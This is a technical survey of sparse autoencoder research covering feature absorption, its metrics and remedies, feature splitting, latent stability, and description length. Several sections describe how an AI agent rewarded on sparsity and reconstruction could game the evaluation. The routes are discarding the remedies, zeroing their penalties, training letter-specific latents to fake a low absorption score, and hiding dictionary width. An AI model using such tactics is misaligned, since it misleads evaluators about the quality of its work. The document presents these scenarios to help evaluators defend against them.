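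| | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 25% of inputs | 20% of inputs |
| Child latent fires on | 5% of inputs | 5% of inputs |
| Child latent's decoder direction | Child | Parent + child |
| L0 of the two latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost with decoder directions of length 1 | 0.30 | 0.271 |

The L1 penalty falls by less than L0 because the sum of two perpendicular unit directions has length $\sqrt{2}$. The child latent's decoder direction is fixed at length 1, so the latent must have an activation of 1.414, and the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414 ≈ 0.271.

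An SAE that mixes features because its L0 is too low still has some reconstruction error. In this example, however, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly with a sixth fewer active latents, so it is strictly better on the sparsity–reconstruction tradeoff.

Chanin and colleagues found that training does reach this solution. They trained a four-latent SAE with an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features, using the firing rates above for the parent and child. When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When the child could occur only with the parent, the parent latent fired only if the child was absent, and the child latent's decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

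### The proof and its assumptions

The appendix of *A is for Absorption* proves that absorption lowers the training loss. Let $f_1$ be the parent, $f_2$ the child, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full absorption. The two latents have these weights:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

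If only the parent is present, the latents take the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. If both are present, the values are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect at every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the expected L1 cost is

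$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls at rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises, so any sparsity penalty of this kind favors full absorption if the child feature ever occurs.

The proof assumes perpendicular features that always have a strength of 1, a child that never occurs without its parent, no constant offsets, and other latents that already work perfectly. It compares only SAEs within this one family of weights, so it shows that absorbing is better than not absorbing, but not that training will produce absorption. The toy experiments provide evidence that training does produce it.

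The proof also lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which makes the L1 penalty smaller than it would be in most SAEs. If the length is fixed at 1, the penalty on an input with both features becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls steadily from 2 to 1.414 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, though the penalty falls by less.

An L1 penalty falls with every small step toward absorption, but L0 drops from two to one only at full absorption, because both latents fire on such an input for every $\delta$ below 1. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, still showed a clear absorption pattern in a toy model with 12 features and $k = 2$. The firing rates in that experiment imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, and absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, just under $k$. The experiment therefore doesn't show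 whether BatchTopK would absorb features if $k$ were already large enough to cover all the active ones.

Real features also vary in strength, which produces partial absorption. The child latent contains a fixed amount of the parent, so the parent latent has to fire weakly to make up any difference. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent took a value of 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both features at full strength, and it did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also occurs without a strict hierarchy. With a child that occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

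### How researchers measure absorption

Testing for absorption requires a general feature whose true cases are known. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters because any token's first letter is easy to check. Their metric works as follows:

1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations, and set aside 20 percent of the tokens for testing.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. Add another latent as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that a letter with separate uppercase and lowercase latents gets both.
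3. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire, up to 200 per letter.
4. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the model's answer.
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the full probe classified correctly.

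The authors chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that the results are not very sensitive to them. In step 5, for instance, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well.

The metric probably underestimates absorption. It misses partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents on the original word has little effect.

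In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Each active latent $i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter's direction, where $a_i$ is its value, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe direction. If the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains, the token's score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

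and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of "starts with S", of which the main latents supply 6 and other latents 2. SAEBench gives this token a score of 2/8, or 0.25. The original metric would give it zero because a main latent fired.

Under SAEBench's default settings, any latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small the contribution. Negative contributions don't count, so small accidental overlaps could add up instead of canceling. A score of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that 5 percent of tokens are missing their general latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a fractional score alongside a stricter measure of full absorption, in which the main latents don't fire and one other latent supplies at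 least 40 percent of the letter's direction.

In the proof, an absorbed parent latent has a negative child component in its encoder but not in its decoder. Chanin and colleagues propose looking for this asymmetry as a check for absorption that needs no labels, though they warn that it can have other causes.

### Where absorption is worst

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption increased as L0 fell and as width grew, with no obvious pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and TopK training. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increased with width, both in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents and in six of the seven architectures they trained. In the seventh, Matryoshka, it increased only slightly.

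This gives an evaluator another reason to avoid a very low L0, but raising L0 can reduce precision. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. No SAE matched the full probe at any L0. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below the 200 to 250 that decoder similarity and probing suggested for layer 12. Chanin and colleagues advise against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages, because the best value differs by letter. Letters are also a narrow sample of what a model represents, so the 100-odd probing tasks behind the higher range deserve more weight.

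### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents, using nested dictionaries made of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors that these dictionaries make on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

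Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary term against dead latents.

In the parent–child example, suppose the parent latent belongs to the smaller dictionary and the child latent only to the larger one. Without absorption, the smaller dictionary fails to reconstruct the child feature on 5 percent of inputs, for an expected error of 0.05. With absorption, it fails to reconstruct both features on those inputs, and the error rises to 0.10. The extra 0.05 exceeds the L1 saving of $0.029\lambda$ unless $\lambda$ is very large.

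Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. They also found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also learned a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fired on "Lily".

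On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained 70 percent of the variance, while BatchTopK explained 72 percent, and it took about 50 percent longer to train. At higher L0 values, the two SAEs damaged the model's predictions by comparable amounts. Their auto-interpretability scores were also comparable, so a reward that combined this score with the sparsity-reconstruction frontier would still not have reflected most of the improvement.

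### OrtSAE

In the parent–child example, absorption raises the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions from 0 to 0.71. OrtSAE adds a penalty on this similarity to an otherwise ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, describe a version that avoids comparing every pair:

1. At each training step, divide the latents randomly into equal groups. The main experiments used eight groups of 8,192.
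2. Within its group, find the other latent whose decoder direction is most similar to each latent's own.
3. Square these highest similarities, average them, and add the result to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

The random grouping keeps the added cost small, and applying the penalty only at every fifth step worked about as well.

| Model and L0 | SAE | Explained variance | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
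| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, L0 40 (Bussmann and colleagues) | BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, L0 70 (Korznikov and colleagues) | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20, L0 70 (Korznikov and colleagues) | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.490 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 |
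| | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 |

OrtSAE reduced absorption by a little over half compared with BatchTopK on layer 20 of both models, and the paper reports a 65 percent reduction on layer 12 of Gemma. OrtSAE's reconstruction error on layer 20 was 3 to 4 percent higher than BatchTopK's. Matryoshka reduced absorption far more, but its error was about 20 percent higher than BatchTopK's on both models.

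OrtSAE still absorbed more than Matryoshka, even though its decoder directions were less similar to each other. On layer 20 of Gemma, a latent's average similarity to its closest neighbor was 0.112 for OrtSAE and 0.148 for Matryoshka. The "short" case suggests why low similarity isn't enough to prevent absorption. Latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the letter direction, but it fired strongly enough to compensate. The OrtSAE penalty squares similarities and doesn't account for how strongly latents fire, so it would penalize a case like that only slightly.

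### SAEBench's comparison of architectures

In the most extensive comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Among the widest Gemma SAEs, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing (a ReLU variant that changes its sparsity penalty during training) and plain ReLU. At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the differences were smaller.

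Matryoshka came fifth on the frontier but did best on five of the eight SAEBench metrics, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200:

- absorption
- sparse probing
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language
- spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted signal such as gender from a classifier of professions
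- Targeted Probe Perturbation, the metric that Chanin later advised against using

The gap widened as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Most architectures got worse at separating concepts, and only Matryoshka generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that its nested dictionaries keep general concepts from fragmenting. Other pairs of architectures also ranked differently on absorption than on the frontier. For example, P-Annealing consistently absorbed less than Gated, although Gated had better loss recovered.

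Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, the lower end of the range that decoder similarity suggests for layer 12. Its lead in removing spurious correlations also didn't appear on Pythia-160M. The authors attribute this to the smaller model's weaker grasp of the concepts in the tests, but the evidence for that lead still comes mainly from one model. The metrics are also not fully independent evidence, since most of them measure whether a few latents capture a concept. The absorption result has the most support, because Korznikov and colleagues found the same large difference on another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B.

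### Newer remedies and the trade with hedging

In the parent–child example, Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but introduce feature hedging. The smaller dictionary has no child latent, so it can lower its error by adding some of the child's direction to the parent latent. With two nested dictionaries weighted equally, adding about 0.11 of the child's direction minimizes their combined error, lowering it from 0.050 to 0.044. Giving the smaller dictionary a weight of 0.75, as in the balanced version from *Feature Hedging*, lowers the amount to about 0.10 but weakens the protection against absorption, because the smaller dictionary's errors count for less.

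Korznikov and colleagues criticize Matryoshka SAEs for hedging and say that OrtSAE avoids the problem, but none of the evaluations they list measures hedging. OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty can separate two latents that share a direction, but it probably doesn't help with hedging caused by a narrow dictionary, because it can't add a latent for a feature that has none.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that the nested losses keep the early latents general but don't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. The paper therefore treats Matryoshka training as a starting point that needs further work to reduce redundancy and keep the latents' meanings stable.

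*C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that targets pairs of latents according to the squared similarity of their decoder directions and grows with how strongly they fire. The paper argues that this protects rare features, which a uniform penalty like OrtSAE's might destroy. In principle, the penalty also suits cases like "short", where an absorbing latent has low similarity but fires strongly, although squaring the similarity would still weaken the effect. The method relies on one latent's total squared activation being sufficiently larger than the other's. This held for 88.1 percent of absorption pairs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption. The paper also reports further gains from combining the penalty with OrtSAE.

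*Tree SAE* (2026) instead aims to learn the hierarchy of features explicitly. It measures absorption with the same first-letter task as most of the other work.

### What a frontier-rewarded agent would do

Among BatchTopK, OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs, the ones that explain more variance also have more absorption on layer 20 of both Gemma and Llama. An agent rewarded for sparsity and reconstruction would therefore keep BatchTopK and discard OrtSAE and Matryoshka, the two methods that reduce absorption.

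Some gains on the frontier also reduce absorption. ReLU SAEs were worst on both scores, so an agent that started with ReLU and discovered BatchTopK would improve both. The conflict appears among the better designs, where an agent working from current methods would start.

Tuning could also undo these remedies. If the agent can adjust the weights of a Matryoshka SAE's nested losses, the frontier reward favors shifting weight to the full dictionary's loss until the SAE is close to an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The same reward favors reducing OrtSAE's penalty toward zero. An evaluator should therefore check these settings in the final training run instead of relying on the architecture's name.

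If absorption is added to the reward, the agent's choice of architecture depends on how heavily it is weighted. Suppose the reward is explained variance minus $c$ times the absorption score. With the layer 20 results for Gemma, the agent would choose BatchTopK if $c$ were below about 0.06, OrtSAE up to about 0.31, and Matryoshka above that. For Llama, the boundaries are about 0.09 and 0.83. At $c = 0.5$, the agent would therefore choose Matryoshka for Gemma and OrtSAE for Llama. These figures come from single tables at one L0, so they illustrate the sensitivity to $c$ and are not recommended settings.

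### Could an agent fix absorption for letters alone?

An agent could probably game the SAEBench absorption score, though this is an inference from how the metric works, and none of these papers tested it. The agent could add 26 latents, one per letter, and train them directly on first-letter labels. The k-sparse probe would select them as the main latents. If they supplied the whole letter direction on each token, the score would be zero, even if the latents for "mammal" or "female name" often failed to fire when they should. Each word begins with only one letter, so the extra latents would add at most about one to L0, which is less than 2 percent of an L0 of 70.

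A milder version could happen without labels or any intent to cheat. A Matryoshka SAE protects a parent latent only if some nested dictionary contains it but not its child. In the SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, more than half of the latents belong only to the largest dictionary, so a parent and child that are both in that group get no protection. First-letter features are common, so their latents are probably in the smaller dictionaries, where protection is strongest. The first-letter score may therefore overstate how well such an SAE handles rarer hierarchies. Choosing the dictionary sizes at random during training would give more pairs some protection, but Bussmann and colleagues used fixed sizes on Gemma because those scored slightly better on their evaluation metrics.

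There is some evidence that the benefits of Matryoshka training extend beyond letters, including the "Lily" example and the SAEBench results on gender, professions and cities. But nobody designed those SAEs to score well on a first-letter reward, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if an agent did. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the absorption test from letters to families of related concepts. An evaluator could do the same with families the agent hasn't seen, including both rare and common parent concepts.

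## Feature splitting: what more latents buy

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a general one as an SAE becomes wider or sparser. Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, but split latents can together cover every case the original did, so researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault. Splitting matters for a reward because a wider SAE can lower its reconstruction error at the same L0 just by dividing known concepts more finely.

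### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in SAEs of increasing width trained on the same one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did: one mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, many more did.

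The split between letters and digits matches a distinction that the model uses. The tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another, and the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features", and that a smaller one returns coarser latents that cover about the same range. But the splits did not form a neat tree, because some latents merged as others divided.

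In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found a simple case of feature splitting in a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L". They count a split whenever adding one more latent to the k-sparse probe from their absorption metric raises its F1 by more than 0.03. The second latent clearly raised F1 for L but barely changed it for N. In the splits they inspected, the added latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, letters split more often at lower L0.

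The rule works for splits into a few large pieces but can miss splits into many small ones. Suppose a letter is divided evenly among 50 latents that never fire on anything else. A probe using $k$ of them has an F1 of $2k/(50+k)$. The gain from one more latent drops below 0.03 after the eighth, so the rule counts eight latents instead of 50. With 100 equal pieces, even the second latent adds less than 0.02, so the rule detects no split.

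### Why more latents lower the error

Suppose a concept has four equally common subtypes. Each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a vector of length 0.5 for its subtype. All five vectors are perpendicular to each other, and the SAE has no bias terms.

| Latents | What they represent | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average of all four subtypes | 1 | 0.1875 |
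| 2 | The average of two subtypes each | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | One complete subtype each | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | The shared concept, plus what is particular to each subtype | 2 | 0 |

Going from one latent to four removes all the reconstruction error without raising L0. The latent that fires now identifies the subtype, but L0 doesn't reflect that extra information because it counts only how many latents fire. The five-latent dictionary keeps a latent for the general concept but has twice the L0, so it does worse on the sparsity–reconstruction tradeoff.

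A single latent can also combine independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colors and three shapes. Six latents, three for the colors and three for the shapes, can represent any colored shape with two active at once. Nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", need only one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the nine-latent one is sparser and has no latent for "blue".

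Width has a large effect on reconstruction error in real SAEs. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty and the same 300 million tokens. As width grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, reconstruction error fell 40 percent, from 1.89 to 1.14, while L0 barely changed, from 42.4 to 43.9. The first doubling alone cut the error by 14 percent. OrtSAE and BatchTopK differed by only 3 to 4 percent at equal width.

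Gao and colleagues had already fitted a formula for this in 2024. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, the normalized error after training to convergence was about

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term is an error that remains at any width. At $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,000 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. To reach 0.30 with the narrower SAE, $k$ would have to rise to about 270. Increasing the width 128-fold therefore reduces the error as much as increasing L0 more than eightfold.

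Some of the gain from adding latents is useful. Gao and colleagues tested how well a single latent could predict the label in 61 classification tasks, whether simple token patterns could explain when latents fire, and whether removing a latent affected only a few of the model's outputs. All three measures generally improved as the number of latents grew. Evaluators therefore cannot dismiss such a gain as mere splitting, but they need more than reconstruction error to tell splitting from useful improvement.

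### Tiling a continuous feature

Splitting eventually stops if a concept has a fixed number of subtypes. But some features may be continuous, such as a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its error indefinitely by dividing that one feature among more latents. If $n$ evenly spaced latents cover a circle of radius 1 and only the nearest one fires, the average squared error is 0.182 for four latents, 0.050 for eight and 0.006 for 24.

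Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether this could use up most of a dictionary. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous shape instead of lying along a single direction. They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features, giving $n_i$ latents to feature $i$ to minimize

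$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs and $L_i$ is the loss on it. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and a wider SAE simply learns rarer features. With manifolds, another latent on a common feature may lower the loss more than the first latent on a rare one.

If feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each manifold falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width $N$ when $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, an SAE ten times as wide finds about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

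Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows either rate for a language model. A circle alone should not cause the problem, because the error in the calculation above falls quickly, roughly as the inverse square of the number of latents. Covering a shape with $D$ dimensions this way gives a $\beta$ of about $2/D$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the shape would need more than four dimensions to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs stopped tiling early when the points varied in their distance from the center as well as in direction. They consider this perhaps their most important observation, since real manifolds may vary in the same way. If an SAE were tiling heavily, many latents should have a neighbor with a cosine similarity close to 1, which an evaluator can check from the decoder weights.

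### Stitching: new information or finer cuts

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to separate the two things that extra latents do. It moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE. On average this lowers the error and raises L0.
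3. If the similarity is higher, call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it usually raises the error, because the SAE then represents the same information twice. Swap it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead, along with any other latents that match them. On average this lowers both the error and L0.

Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of them fired on "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Narrow SAEs therefore miss some information, rather than just describing everything more coarsely.

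The same comparison could show where an agent's improvement came from. If an agent submits a wider SAE, an evaluator can stitch in only the novel latents and measure how much of the gain remains. The division between novel and other latents is only approximate, because similarity does not perfectly predict a latent's effect and the similarity threshold varies by model. Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploratory analysis.

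### Meta-SAEs: taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tested whether large dictionaries consist partly of such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE.

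The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the parts with the nearest latents from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

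But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for a latent like "Einstein". The result also doesn't establish which level the model uses. A model may well represent Einstein as a unit and still place that unit near "scientist". Absorption could also contribute to the result, since it would put the direction for "starts with E" into the Einstein latent.

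### How many latents recur across seeds

If SAEs discovered a fixed set of features, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights should learn much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two such SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

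SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 percent of their latents on Pythia-160M, where each SAE had about 32,000 latents, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, though the latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

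The overlap fell as width or $k$ increased and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which usually reconstruct better at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may overstate how often latents recur.

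Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75 percent of the time on average. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 75 percent figure is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's, because these SAEs were narrower and only their decoder directions were compared.

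Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Yet together they covered similar regions of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE was dividing the same region differently, as would happen if there were many equally good ways to split a concept.

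They also pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE of the original width from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Stability can therefore be improved with little loss in sparsity and reconstruction, but an agent rewarded only for those two has no reason to do the extra runs.

### A choice of resolution, or no fixed units

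On one view, splitting only changes the level of detail at which an SAE represents concepts. Chanin and colleagues say that the two L latents are not necessarily a problem, because both are easy to find and some tasks call for the distinction. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a narrow SAE can serve as a summary of a wide one. On this view, a split would be a failure if it lost the general concept, so that nobody could reassemble it from the pieces, or if it used latents for distinctions of no use.

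Even this second test is hard to apply. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for the letter P in a narrow SAE became many latents for P in different contexts. They judged the contextual latents more faithful because they had different effects on the model's predictions. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites the same P latents as an example of undesirable splitting that wastes capacity.

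The opposing view is that there is no fixed list of units to find at any scale. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible latents, and Paulo and Belrose describe SAE latents as a useful way of dividing up activation space. On this view, splitting is expected, and the mistake is to treat one dictionary as an inventory of the model. A safety argument based on checking every latent in one SAE for deception and finding none would fail, because another seed or width might have produced a deception latent that the first SAE lacked.

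Bricken and colleagues' conjecture suggests that dictionaries should converge on a fixed list of features as they grow, but Paulo and Belrose found less overlap at greater width. This is evidence against a fixed list, but it isn't decisive, because some of the disagreement between wide SAEs could come from too little training. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs need more tokens to converge, roughly in proportion to $n^{0.6}$, while Paulo and Belrose generally trained on the same 8 billion tokens. Still, no current SAE justifies a claim to have listed a model's features. Using latents as tools for a particular task requires much less, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width that works best for the task.

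### Fixing or pricing width

Neither view justifies rewarding an agent for a gain it got by adding latents. If width isn't penalized, the agent's easiest option is to train the widest SAE its compute allows. On the GPT-2 SAEs, that would have reduced error by 40 percent without any new method.

The simplest solution is for the evaluator to fix the width and compare each submission with a baseline of the same width. The limit should apply to the total number of decoder directions. Otherwise an agent could split the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, route each token to one of them, and report the width of only one SAE.

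A fixed width rules out submissions that need a different size, so an evaluator might prefer to charge for latents. Description length is the best-developed way to do this. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its value, at $B$ bits, and which of the $D$ latents it is, at $\log_2 D$ bits. An upper bound on the cost per token is therefore

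$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

With an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits for a GPT-2 activation. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible 128-token sequence. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but it multiplies two terms that the formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

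Description lengths can be meaningfully compared only between SAEs with about the same reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths to the same error on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description length had latents that resembled pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs memorized whole digits, while narrower, denser ones learned small fragments.

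Description length can also discourage some splitting that L0 always rewards. Suppose two features each occur in 10 percent of inputs, and an SAE can add a third latent for inputs that contain both. For this case, Ayonrinde and colleagues measure description length more exactly, using the entropy of each latent's on–off pattern, which is the average number of bits needed to send that pattern.

| How often both features occur | L0 without the third latent | L0 with it | Bits without it | Bits with it |
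|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

L0 falls in both cases, but the description gets shorter only when the features often occur together.

### How weak the price is

For language models, the bound charges too little to control width. Doubling the dictionary adds just one bit per active latent. Combining the formula with Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, at 7 bits per value, gives:

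| Active latents | Width | Predicted error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,000 | 0.42 | 768 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.30 | 992 |
| 270 | 131,000 | 0.30 | about 6,500 |

An agent asked for the shortest description at an error of 0.30 would choose the wide SAE, whose description is much shorter. It would also have reason to make the SAE even wider. If the fit extrapolates, 16 active latents out of about 430 million would need only around 570 bits. The bound overstates the number of bits needed to identify the active latents, because their order doesn't matter. The exact number is $\log_2\binom{D}{L_0}$. Using this lowers all the figures but does not change the ranking.

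The formula also omits the decoder, on the grounds that the sender transmits it only once. Including it would penalize wider SAEs, but the size of the penalty would depend on how large a dataset the evaluator chose. At 7 bits per number, the decoder of the widest GPT-2 SAE takes about 528 million bits, which is under 2 bits per token over 300 million tokens but about 528 bits per token over one million.

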